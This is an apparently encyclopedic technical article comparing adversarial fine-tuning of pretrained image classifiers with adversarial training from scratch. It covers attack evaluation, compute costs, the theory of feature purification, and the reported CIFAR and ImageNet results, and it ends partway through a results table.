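# Adversarial and alignment training: starting from pretrained weights or from scratch

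## What is being compared, and how the cost is counted

Adversarial training trains neural networks to withstand inputs deliberately altered to cause mistakes. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, because a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice can turn a correct classification into a wrong one. Alignment training is a broader and vaguer term for getting a model, now usually a language model, to behave as its developers intend. Both add an objective that ordinary training lacks, and developers have to decide whether to add it from the first training step or later, to a model that has already learned its task.

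Developers usually face this choice when they already have a model that performs well but is not robust, or not aligned. They can fine-tune it, which means continuing to train from its existing parameters (the *baseline weights*) under the new objective. Or they can train a new model *from scratch*, starting from randomly initialised parameters, with the objective present throughout. Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020), in *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, argued for fine-tuning on the practical ground that a team may be unable to repeat the original training, for example when it used a pipeline of transfer learning or a billion weakly labelled images. Fine-tuning also takes less compute, at least for someone who already has the model. Whether it works as well depends on what the baseline weights contain and how much of that a short run can change.

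### The adversarial training objective

The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Ordinary training, or *clean training*, looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small, where the loss L(θ, x, y) measures how wrong the model's output is on an input x with correct label y. Adversarial training puts an attacker inside that average:

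$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here 𝒟 is the distribution of labelled images, δ is the perturbation the attacker adds, and ε is the *perturbation limit*. The norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a limit of 8/255 lets every pixel value change by up to 8 on the 0 to 255 brightness scale. Some papers instead limit the Euclidean size of the change (the ℓ2 norm), and a figure measured under one norm is a poor guide to the figure under the other.

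The inner maximisation has no closed-form solution for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues approximate it by *projected gradient descent*, or PGD, which repeats the following step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

For each pixel, the gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. The attack moves every pixel by a fixed amount α in that direction, and the projection Π then brings any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues ran seven steps with α = 2 and ε = 8, starting from a random point within the limit. After the last step, the perturbed image replaces the original, and training updates the network's weights as usual.

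In early work on training this way from the first step, Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD ended up predicting one fixed class for every image, even though the same networks could learn to classify accurately under clean training. They attributed this to a shortage of capacity, and their remedy was a larger network. Still, the result shows that the adversarial objective can be hard to learn under conditions where the clean one is not.

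### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the choice of attack

*Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. *Robust accuracy* is the share it classifies correctly under attack within the limit. The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% clean accuracy after clean training and 87.3% after adversarial training. With the same weights and limit, the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy was 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, because it includes every image on which one particular attack failed, and a better attack may succeed on some of them.

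How loose that bound can be became clear with Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They traced the failures of PGD partly to its fixed step size, which suits some models and not others, and partly to the usual cross-entropy loss. Write z for the model's raw output scores and p for the probabilities computed from them. The gradient that PGD follows is then

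$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i \nabla_x z_i .$$

If the model assigns the correct class a probability very close to 1, every coefficient in this expression is close to 0, and in finite-precision arithmetic the whole gradient rounds to 0. PGD then has no direction to move in. Multiplying all the output scores by a large constant causes this without changing any predictions, so a model can look robust only because its scores are large.

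Their replacement, *AutoAttack*, runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, and one of these uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the classification, and the fourth is a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts against robust accuracy if any of the four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 models from recent papers. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than originally reported, by more than ten points in 13 cases. One CIFAR-10 model fell from a reported 55.0% to 43.48%, and another from 66.9% to 26.93%.

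The largest drops are in unusual defences. The drop is smaller for plain adversarial training, where a released model from Mądry's group went from 47.04% to 44.04%. With a stronger version of PGD (40 steps and a different loss), the remaining gap is about one point, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. AutoAttack is still the usual yardstick. In August 2026, Johnson and Rim found it reliably stronger than their own PGD attack with thousands of iterations, in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*. A difference of two or three points between fine-tuning and training from scratch therefore means nothing if one figure comes from PGD and the other from AutoAttack.

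The right ceiling for robust accuracy is also below 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the CIFAR-10 images that AutoAttack had used to fool their best model, and estimated that roughly a tenth of adversarial images at a perturbation limit of 8/255 no longer fit their original label. The human study was small, but their separate extrapolation from model size and data also levelled off near 90%.

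### Robust and non-robust features

Why clean training leaves a model so exposed is a question about what it learns. The most influential answer is that of Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f from an image to a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

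$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho > 0 .$$

It is *robust* if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation, that is, if for some γ > 0

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta} \; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma .$$

A *non-robust feature* predicts the label on ordinary images, but a small perturbation can make it predict the wrong one. Clean training does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features, since both lower the loss. Adversarial training penalises reliance on the non-robust ones.

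To show that such features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues trained classifiers on images that look mislabelled to a person. For example, they took a CIFAR-10 image of a dog, chose "cat" as the target class, and perturbed the image slightly until a clean-trained model classified it as a cat. They then labelled it "cat" and added it to a new training set. When the target classes were chosen at random, a fresh network trained only on these images scored 63.3% on the ordinary, correctly labelled test set, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

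Some of that 63.3% could come from traces of robust features that leak through the perturbation, and the paper cites work by Gabriel Goh that measured a small effect of this kind. The stricter version assigns targets by a fixed rule, so every dog gets the target "cat" and every cat gets some third class. The visible features are now consistently paired with the wrong label, so a network that relied on them would do badly on the real test set, but accuracy was still 43.7%. That figure is hard to explain unless the perturbations carry patterns that actually occur with the target class.

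In a converse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep, as far as possible, only the features that an adversarially trained model used. Clean training on these images produced a classifier with substantial robust accuracy on the original test set. When they used a clean-trained model to rebuild the images instead, the resulting classifier had almost none. Vulnerability therefore depends partly on the data, not only on the training method.

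Several later papers dispute how widely the account applies. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that features as useful as natural ones should by themselves support good general representations, not just the classification of one dataset. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) classifies some adversarial images as "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights and add no predictive pattern. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for this, since Preetum Nakkiran had already constructed such examples. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesizes that many non-robust features are small parts of robust ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, and so can't be cleanly separated from them.

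These disagreements bear on the choice of starting point. Any clean training run would learn the useful but brittle patterns in the data, so a model fine-tuned from clean weights would start with them. A new random start would avoid the bugs specific to one set of weights but produce new ones. If brittle and robust features overlap, fine-tuning has to alter the brittle ones because it can't switch them off separately, which fits the claim that fine-tuning refines features already present.

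### Where training starts, and which layers change

Adversarial training can start from random parameters, from weights pretrained with clean training (a *standard start*), or from weights pretrained with adversarial training (a *robust start*). Papers often call training from either kind of pretrained weights "fine-tuning", although the fine-tuning has to supply the robustness itself only with a standard start.

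The comparison also depends on how much of the network may change. *Full fine-tuning* updates every parameter. The alternative that takes the least compute freezes the network and trains only the last layer, which turns the final internal features into class scores. Last-layer training can change only how much weight each feature gets, so any brittle feature from a standard start stays as brittle as it was.

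Both distinctions affect results. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) reports adversarial fine-tuning of 40 pretrained networks on six datasets, using either 50 or 5 epochs of full fine-tuning, or 50 epochs on the last layer alone (an *epoch* is one pass through the training data). Robustly pretrained networks clearly did best when resources were limited, while networks with ordinary supervised pretraining did better when there was enough compute. Full fine-tuning was best overall. The study did not train any networks from random parameters, so it doesn't show how fine-tuning compares with training from scratch.

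There is also middle ground between the last layer and the whole network. In *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020), which covers the transfer of robust ImageNet models to six other datasets, updating one or three blocks of layers worked better than updating none or all nine. (ImageNet is a much larger photograph collection and the usual source of pretrained image models.)

### The cost of an adversarial epoch

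Each PGD step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network to obtain the gradient for the image. The weight update needs one more of each. With K attack steps, an adversarial epoch therefore costs about K + 1 clean epochs, the rule given by Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) has the same derivation and treats the result as a minimum for a whole training run, because the harder objective may also need more epochs. If one clean epoch is the unit, then

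$$\text{cost} = E_{\text{clean}} + (K+1)\,E_{\text{adv}} .$$

Measured times are usually somewhat lower than the rule gives. On CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues recorded 780 minutes for clean training and 5,418 minutes with K = 7, a factor of 6.9 rather than 8. For K = 10, where the rule gives 11, Bartoldson and colleagues put the factor at 9 for a common variant of the loss. Johnson and Rim fitted their epoch times on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, as 5.4 + 2.65K seconds, so an epoch with ten steps takes only 5.9 times as long as a clean one. In their set-up, an attack step took about half as long as a weight update, probably because the attack step needs no gradients for the weights.

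Suppose training from scratch takes 100 adversarial epochs with K = 10, while fine-tuning takes 10 such epochs and starts from a model trained cleanly for 200 epochs.

| Route | Clean epochs charged | Adversarial epochs | Cost by the K + 1 rule | Cost at Johnson and Rim's factor of 5.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0 | 100 | 1,100 | 590 |
| Fine-tuning, model already in hand | 0 | 10 | 110 | 59 |
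| Fine-tuning, pretraining charged | 200 | 10 | 310 | 259 |

For a developer who already has the model, fine-tuning takes a tenth of the compute of training from scratch, whichever factor applies. If pretraining is counted, training from scratch takes 3.5 times as much compute as fine-tuning under the rule and 2.3 times as much at the measured factor. Pretraining can be left out if the model exists for other reasons, and *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* makes the same point about robust models that anyone can download. Someone who has no model and wants only a single robust classifier should count all of it.

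The compute in an epoch also depends on the dataset. In *Efficient Adversarial Training With Data Pruning* (2022), run time is proportional to network passes times examples times epochs. An ImageNet epoch covers about 1.28 million training images, while a CIFAR-10 epoch covers 50,000. Ninety epochs of ImageNet pretraining therefore equal about 2,300 CIFAR-10 epochs by image count, without accounting for ImageNet's larger images. If all of this pretraining were counted toward one CIFAR-10 classifier, it alone would be about twice the 1,100 units for training from scratch.

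Training time also varies among from-scratch methods. Shafahi and colleagues reused the gradients from weight updates to perturb the images, and trained a CIFAR-10 model in 785 minutes with 46.8% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, against 45.8% for the 5,418-minute model. Wong (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, used a single attack step from a random starting point and reached 45% against PGD at 8/255 in six minutes, partly thanks to general techniques for fast training. Both results were measured with PGD, so they may slightly overstate the models' robustness. Anyone who claims that fine-tuning saves time ought to name the from-scratch method used for comparison, since these shortcuts are already roughly ten times faster than seven-step PGD without any pretrained model.

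Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020), in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, replaced the early phase of adversarial training with clean training. This cut total training time by a factor of up to 2.5, with comparable or better accuracy. The method falls between the two routes because adversarial training in effect starts from cleanly trained weights, but both phases happen in a single run.

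### Pretraining and post-training in language models

A language model acquires most of its abilities in *pretraining*, where it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus. *Post-training* covers later stages, such as supervised fine-tuning on example responses and preference optimisation, which makes the responses that raters prefer more likely. Developers do most alignment work in post-training, which corresponds roughly to fine-tuning from a standard start. A *pretraining intervention* is the counterpart of training from scratch. It changes the pretraining data or objective to improve safety or alignment, for instance by removing dangerous material from the corpus.

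The analogy is loose, mainly because alignment has no single agreed perturbation limit or score. An image attack has to stay within ε, and the test set supplies the correct label. Attacks on a language model can rewrite the whole prompt. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) limits the number of attempts, measures an attack's effort by the computation it uses, and has a safety judge give a yes-or-no verdict on each response. The same model could get a different score with a different judge or more attempts. Much of what people mean by alignment, such as honesty when nobody is attacking, involves no perturbation.

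The rule for counting compute applies only partly to language models. Some developers run an inner attack while fine-tuning a language model, and the compute estimates in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) again grow with the number of inner steps. Training only an adapter, a small add-on set of weights, does not remove that extra compute, because the clean and perturbed inputs still pass through the full model. Ordinary post-training has no inner attack loop, and it takes little compute compared with pretraining because it usually processes far less text.

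## Feature purification: a theory of what adversarial training changes

*Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) gives the most exact statement of the idea that fine-tuning refines features already present in the baseline weights. Allen-Zhu and Li argue that adversarial training mainly cleans a small part of each feature that clean training has already learned, which they call *feature purification*, and that it neither learns new robust features nor removes the non-robust ones. They prove this for a small network on synthetic data and support it with measurements on two image classifiers. By a feature they mean the weight vector of one neuron, the input pattern to which that neuron responds most strongly, whereas Ilyas and colleagues used the word for any function of the image.

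### Sparse inputs and dense mixtures

The synthetic inputs follow a *sparse coding* model, a common simplified description of images, text and speech:

$$x = Mz + \xi, \qquad y = \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_j w^\star_j z_j\Big).$$

The columns M₁, …, M_d of the matrix M are perpendicular vectors of length 1, each representing one elementary pattern. The vector z gives the amount of each pattern in the input. Only about k of its d entries are nonzero, where k is smaller than √d. These entries are typically about 1/√k in size, so the whole signal has length about 1. The last term, ξ, is noise. The label y depends on a weighted sum of the patterns, with weights w*_j of similar size.

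Each neuron computes the inner product of its weight vector with x. If the result is within a threshold b of zero, the neuron outputs zero; otherwise it outputs the result moved b closer to zero. The network adds up these outputs and predicts the sign of the total. Ideally, each neuron would respond to exactly one direction M_j.

Clean training from random weights comes close to that. Some neurons start with weights that happen to lean slightly towards one direction, and gradient descent strengthens the lean until this direction dominates. But it also adds a little of everything else. Leaving out small factors, such a neuron ends up as

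$$w_i \approx \underbrace{\Theta(1)\,M_j}_{\text{pure feature}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j'\neq j}\Theta\!\left(\tfrac{k}{d}\right) w^\star_{j'} M_{j'}}_{\text{dense mixture}},$$

where Θ(·) means "equal up to a constant factor".

The *dense mixture* is a by-product of gradient descent. Each step moves a neuron's weights in the direction that agrees best with the label, averaged over the examples that activate the neuron. Since the label is the sign of the sum of w*_j z_j, the label times that sum is never negative, so every step has a positive component along the sum of all w*_j M_j. Gradient descent adds this component because a small move along it lowers the loss, even if the direction is of no use to the finished classifier, and the component builds up over many steps. According to Allen-Zhu and Li, this happens even if clean training starts from perfectly pure features.

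Clean accuracy does not suffer, because an ordinary input x contains only k of the d patterns and hardly overlaps with the mixture v. The inner product of v and x is at most about (k/d)‖x‖, up to logarithmic factors. A perturbation δ that contains a little of every pattern, with the right signs, has an inner product with v of about (k/√d)‖δ‖. For the same length, the perturbation therefore moves the neuron about √d times as much as an ordinary input does, and it also moves all the other neurons.

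The clean-trained network therefore classifies nearly all ordinary inputs correctly but almost none of the attacked ones. The proof allows unlimited training data and a penalty on large weights, so overfitting can't be the cause. The direction of the attack depends on the data, not the initial weights, which would explain why one perturbation often fools several independently trained networks. For the same reason, clean training from a new random start reproduces the weakness in this model.

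### A numerical illustration

This example uses made-up numbers to show the mechanism. There are 10,000 directions, and the input has 25 active features, each of size 0.2 and all positive, so the input has length 1. There is one unit per direction, with a threshold of 0.05, and every w*_j is 1, so the correct label is positive. After clean training, each unit's weights are its own direction plus 0.005 times each of the others.

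On the clean input, a unit whose own feature is absent receives 25 × 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.025 through its mixture, which is below the threshold, so the unit stays inactive. The attacker then subtracts 0.0015 along every direction. This perturbation has a length of only 0.15, but it shifts every unit by 0.075 through the mixture and by another 0.0015 through the unit's own direction.

| | Mixed weights, clean | Mixed weights, attacked | Purified weights, clean | Purified weights, attacked |
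|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 25 units with an active feature | 0.224 | 0.1475 | 0.2 | 0.1985 |
| Each of the other 9,975 units | 0.025 | −0.0515 | 0 | −0.0015 |
| Network output after thresholds | 4.35 | −12.45 | 3.75 | 3.71 |

With mixed weights, all 10,000 units fire. The 9,975 irrelevant ones barely cross the threshold, but their combined output outweighs that of the 25 that carry the signal, and the prediction flips. With purified weights, the irrelevant units stay below the threshold and the output hardly changes. No perturbation of length 0.15 can lower the purified output by more than 0.75. The two sets of weights are still close. Each mixed weight vector has length √1.25, so its cosine similarity with its purified counterpart is 1/√1.25, or about 0.9.

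### Why the hidden weights have to move

A linear classifier does worse on the same input. It adds up all 10,000 amounts without a threshold and gets a score of 5. An attacker can cancel that score by subtracting 0.0005 along every direction, a perturbation of length 0.05. Discarding small signals protects the purified network.

Allen-Zhu and Li extend this point to a much larger family, models based on the *neural tangent kernel*. Such a model approximates a network by fixing its hidden features at their random initial values and learning only how to combine them. For suitable levels of sparsity, every such model with a polynomial number of neurons misclassifies at least about half of its inputs under attack, which is no better than guessing between two classes. So does every polynomial of constant degree. This holds even when a linear rule perfectly separates the clean data and the attack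 can change each coordinate by at most 1/k¹⁰⁰. An adversarially trained two-layer network withstands perturbations of about 1/k¹·⁷⁶.

So a robust network needs hidden weights that have moved away from their random values. The bound doesn't cover features fixed at their clean-trained values. Training only the last layer on those features leaves every neuron's mixture unchanged, so the hidden weights have to change here too, but the change can be slight.

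### Measuring the change

To compare weight vectors in real networks, Allen-Zhu and Li use the absolute value of the cosine between them:

$$\theta(u,u') = \frac{|\langle u,u'\rangle|}{\|u\|_2\,\|u'\|_2}.$$

It is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones. Let w⁽⁰⁾ be a neuron's initial weights, w its weights after clean training, and w′ its weights after adversarial training that starts from w. Feature purification then amounts to three conditions:

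1. For most neurons, θ(w⁽⁰⁾, w) and θ(w⁽⁰⁾, w′) are at most a small constant such as 0.2, so training has moved the weights far from where they began.
2. For most neurons, θ(w, w′) is at least a large constant such as 0.8, so adversarial training has kept most of what clean training found.
3. For most pairs of different neurons, θ is at most a small constant such as 0.2. Otherwise the second condition could hold simply because all the neurons looked alike.

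In the two-layer proof, these constants approach 0 and 1 as d grows. The value of 0.8 suggested for real networks allows a larger change than "a small part of each feature" implies, because at a cosine of 0.8, 36% of the new vector's squared length lies outside the old direction.

The measurements come from AlexNet and ResNet-34, an older and a more modern convolutional network, both trained on CIFAR-10, and Allen-Zhu and Li report the predicted pattern in both. In ResNet-34, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 0% to above 42%, while clean accuracy fell from above 80% to above 65%. The attack took four PGD steps within a Euclidean distance of 1 from the image, with random noise added to the input. (The standard deviation of the noise is 0.25 in the description of the method and 0.5 in the caption to the measurements.)

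How they obtained the ResNet-34 weights matters. They first trained the network adversarially for 50 epochs. Then they froze all layers below the one under study at these robust weights, randomly reinitialized that layer and all later ones, and trained those layers on clean data for another 50 epochs. Finally, they trained the same layers adversarially and stopped as soon as accuracy matched that of the first stage, because they thought a longer run might change individual neurons so much that two of them could swap places.

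The high correlations therefore show that a robust solution exists near the clean-trained one, but they don't show that adversarial training would stay near the clean-trained solution if it kept running. The setup also differs somewhat from starting with an ordinary pretrained model, whose lower layers are not robust. However, the robust lower layers did not make the network robust by themselves, since robust accuracy was still 0% after the clean stage.

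The same paper compares the two starting points more directly by adversarially training an entire ResNet-34 from each. Each cell gives robust accuracy, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Attack in training and evaluation | Random start | Clean-trained start |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, limit 4/255 | 61.4% (82.3%) | 61.9% (83.9%) |
| ℓ∞, limit 8/255 | 45.7% (71.6%) | 46.0% (73.7%) |
| ℓ2, radius 0.5 | 59.8% (78.3%) | 60.0% (79.2%) |
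| ℓ2, radius 1 | 42.3% (64.3%) | 42.2% (65.5%) |

Robust accuracy is the same to within half a point, and clean accuracy is one or two points higher when training starts from clean-trained weights. All these figures rely on PGD, but the comparison is fair because both columns use the same attack. It covers only the final result, not how long each route took.

### Close weights and short training

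Even a small correction to the weights can take many gradient steps if the gradient towards it is weak. The theory therefore does not establish that a model with nearly the right weights needs only a short run of adversarial training.

The theorem does allow a comparison between the lengths of the clean and adversarial phases. Clean training takes at least about d¹·⁰¹/η steps, where η is the step size, and the adversarial phase takes about k²/η. In the case that Allen-Zhu and Li spell out, k is d⁰·³⁶, so the adversarial phase takes roughly d⁰·⁷²/η steps and is shorter. But Allen-Zhu and Li prove no matching result for adversarial training from random weights. They expect that such a run would avoid learning the dense mixtures in the first place, instead of learning them and then forgetting them. If so, training from scratch would skip purification, but the proof doesn't settle which route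 is quicker. The ResNet-34 experiment hints that fine-tuning is quicker, since the last stage usually took fewer than 50 epochs to match the first, but that stage had robust lower layers to build on.

The proof also assumes a two-layer network, with output weights fixed at 1 and thresholds that rise on a preset schedule, and data that are sparse combinations of perpendicular patterns. There is some evidence that images resemble such data. In examples from CIFAR-10, about 4% of the first-layer features of an adversarially trained AlexNet were enough to rebuild an image. Perturbations that fooled clean-trained networks needed many more of these features than perturbations that fooled robust networks, as the theory predicts. Allen-Zhu and Li call the work provisional and point out that natural images have much richer structure than sparsity.

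### Purification during pretraining

If purified features make a network robust, a developer could also purify them during pretraining and leave later users with an easier job. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (Xing, Lin and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case for nearly the same data model. It studies the best solutions instead of the path of gradient descent, so its result doesn't depend on the optimiser, but it can't show how long training takes.

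Their central observation is that an attack on an unpurified unit can exploit patterns that the input does not contain. With purified units, an attack of size ε raises the loss by an amount of order ε√k, because it can exploit only the k active features. If each unit mixes m patterns, the increase can grow to ε√(mk). Many networks, both pure and mixed, minimise the clean loss equally well, but only the pure ones, in which nearly every unit responds to a single pattern, also come close to minimising the adversarial loss.

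They find the same effect in *contrastive* pretraining, where the model sees pairs of inputs without class labels and learns to tell whether both show the same object. The pressure to purify comes from pairs that show different objects. An attack that adds a pattern to one view of an object has little effect when the other view also lacks that pattern, but it can have a large one when the second input shows a different object that contains the pattern.

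Robustness then carries over to a new task. If pretraining has purified the hidden units completely and the new data consist of the same patterns, clean training of the last layer alone keeps the increase in loss at the lower level, ε√k. After clean pretraining there is no such guarantee. Xing and colleagues tested this with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, against PGD at 8/255:

| Pretraining | Training of a new last layer | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
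|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 95.5% | 0.1% |
| Clean | Adversarial | 47.7% | 10.9% |
| Adversarial | Clean | 84.7% | 42.9% |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | 83.6% | 48.4% |
| Adversarial | None (original last layer kept) | 81.0% | 49.5% |

The second row supports the argument about fixed features, since adversarially training only the last layer raised robust accuracy by about 11 points but halved clean accuracy. It does not test adversarial fine-tuning of the whole network, which Xing and colleagues leave as an open question. The third row is an easy test of transfer because both phases used CIFAR-10, though Xing and colleagues report a similar pattern after pretraining on CIFAR-100.

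This kind of inheritance probably depends on keeping the hidden layers frozen. Clean training adds dense mixtures even to pure features, so clean fine-tuning of every layer should gradually undo the purification.

### Rival accounts and later tests

Yuanzhi Li also co-wrote a paper with a different theory, *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024). It models each input as a set of patches, a few containing a strong, robust feature of the class and many containing a weak, non-robust one. In clean training, the network learns the weak features faster because there are so many of them. Once they are enough to fit the data, the gradient fades before the network has learned much about the robust ones. Adversarial training begins the same way, but when the network relies heavily enough on the weak features, the attack can erase them. The network then stops learning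 them, and the robust features come to dominate. In a simulation, robust accuracy stayed at zero until about epoch 150. Experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) showed the same contrast between clean and adversarial training.

The two theories make opposite predictions about how fine-tuning changes the weights. In Li and Li's model, the robust and non-robust features of a class are perpendicular, so a clean-trained neuron and its robust counterpart would have a cosine near 0 rather than 0.9. Fine-tuning would have to build the robust feature almost from nothing. Starting from clean-trained weights still need not be bad, because adversarial training from random weights goes through a non-robust phase anyway. Their theorems cover only random starts, so this remains a guess.

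Zhou and Pei (2025), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, use the dense-mixture formula to argue that a clean-trained model can help adversarial training. When a network begins to learn a second feature of a class, that feature still has an unpurified mixture, which an attacker can exploit on images that the network already classified well using the first feature. Learning the second feature may therefore raise the adversarial loss, so adversarial training may never learn it, whereas clean training would. They report that a method based on this idea, using clean training to guide adversarial training, had higher clean and robust accuracy than related methods on benchmark datasets. These results support the method more directly than they support the derivation behind it, which treats k as the number of classes, although k is the number of active patterns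 in the original theory.

Most of the newer tests concern *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then have to overlap, so each responds slightly to many others, much as a neuron with a dense mixture does. The cause is different, since in Allen-Zhu and Li's theory gradient descent mixes the directions even though there is room for all of them. In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), none of 1,000 attacks succeeded on a small model with enough dimensions to keep its features perpendicular, which agrees with the claim that pure features are robust.

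Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. In the examples they compared, features overlapped about twice as much in the clean-trained network as in the adversarially trained one. Yet the overall arrangement of the features was very similar. Of the results in this later work, this comes closest to a small clean-up of existing features. For real networks, they have only indirect evidence. Tools that break a network's activity down into separate features did so more accurately for robust versions of ResNet-18 than for the ordinary one.

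Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used the same kind of toy model and got a result that contradicts the claim that adversarial training removes no features. He made 30 features strong (robust) and 70 weak (non-robust), and the adversarially trained networks dropped exactly those 70 at every level of sparsity he tried. The clean-trained networks dropped none at the two highest levels. However, the design makes this outcome likely. Non-robust features never exceeded 0.2, while the attack's limit was a tenth of the average input length, or roughly 1 at the highest sparsity. The attack could therefore be about five times as large as any non-robust feature, so representing those features would help the network little.

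The number of features can also go up. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), adversarial training tended to reduce the number of features on harder tasks and increase it in networks with more capacity. On three-class tasks, the number rose at a moderate perturbation limit of 0.1, then fell at 0.3. These results don't fit a general rule that adversarial training neither adds nor removes features. They also don't refute purification in a pretrained model, because Gorton and Lewis, and Elimadi, compared networks trained separately from the start rather than following the same neurons from clean training into adversarial fine-tuning.

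## Ten epochs of adversarial fine-tuning on CIFAR and ImageNet

The theory of feature purification doesn't establish how long adversarial fine-tuning has to run. Jeddi and colleagues claimed that ten epochs are enough. On CIFAR-10, their fine-tuned model was more robust than a model trained adversarially from scratch, and fine-tuning took less than a tenth of the time. Fine-tuning does save time for anyone who already has a model trained on clean data, but it probably doesn't improve robustness, because the from-scratch models seem to have trained for too long.

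Gupta and colleagues proposed a similar switch from clean to adversarial training ten months before Jeddi and colleagues, who believed they were the first to make an arbitrary pretrained network robust without adversarial training from scratch. Jeddi and colleagues added the very short adversarial phase and a learning-rate schedule designed for it.

### The argument from overfitting

A network overfits when it learns its training examples in ways that don't carry over to new ones. In clean training, the network has to classify only one point per image correctly, while adversarial training with an ℓ∞ limit requires it to be correct throughout a small box around each image. Jeddi and colleagues argue that the boundary between classes then bends around the boxes of the training images, and that test images near the boundary are more likely to fall on the wrong side.

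Jeddi and colleagues start from earlier work by Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues, who found that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was more than 50 percentage points higher on the training images than on the test images, and concluded that robust training needs more data. Collecting far more data and training adversarially on it would be very expensive, so Jeddi and colleagues instead changed the *learning rate*, which sets the size of each weight update. The usual schedule keeps the learning rate constant for many epochs (a plateau) and then cuts it sharply. When they trained a small residual network, PreAct ResNet-18, with this schedule, robust accuracy on the training images kept rising after the cut, but on the test images it rose slightly and then declined.

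The main experiment on plateau length compared six learning-rate schedules for fine-tuning the same clean-trained ResNet-18. The schedules differed only in how long they held the rate constant before each halving. With longer plateaus, the network fitted the training images better under attack, but both clean and robust accuracy on the test images fell.

They took this as evidence that a well-designed schedule reduces overfitting. However, a schedule with short plateaus also stops learning sooner. With one-epoch plateaus, the learning rate after ten epochs is about a thousandth of its initial value, whereas with five-epoch plateaus it is still a quarter. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the schedule's shape from that of the total amount of adversarial training.

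### Slow start, fast decay

The full recipe begins with 200 epochs of clean training on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, or with a publicly available ResNet-50 for ImageNet. Ten epochs of adversarial fine-tuning follow, and the learning rate goes through three phases:

1. It starts low. Adversarial images are new to the network, and large updates at this point could make it forget what it has learned about ordinary images.
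2. It rises smoothly over the first few epochs, so that the network learns the adversarial images faster.
3. It then drops quickly, so that the weights settle before the network has had time to overfit.

The experiment with six schedules gives some evidence that the fast decay helps. Jeddi and colleagues report no run without the slow start, so its contribution is unknown.

### The reported results

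All robust accuracies in this table come from 20-step PGD at the limit shown. In a name such as WRN-28-10 (a wide residual network), the numbers are the depth and the width multiplier.

| Dataset and limit | Training | Network | Clean | Robust | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | From scratch, PGD | WRN-32-10 | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 min |
| | From scratch, perturbations reused between epochs | WRN-34-10 | 85.71% | 50.96% | 134 min |
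| | Fine-tuning | WRN-28-10 | 88.15% | 51.7% | 486 min |
| | Fine-tuning, 500,000 extra images in pretraining | WRN-28-10 | 88.42% | 52.8% | 486 min |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | From scratch, PGD | WRN-28-10 | 62% | 20.50% | about 5,000 min |
| | From scratch, PGD | WRN-32-10 | 60% | 22.50% | 5,157 min |
| | From scratch, gradients reused | WRN-32-10 | 62.13% | 25.88% | 780 min |
| | Fine-tuning | WRN-28-10 | 68.15% | 23.29% | 486 min |
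| ImageNet, 2/255 | From scratch, PGD | ResNet-50 | 68.0% | 45.0% | about 280 h |
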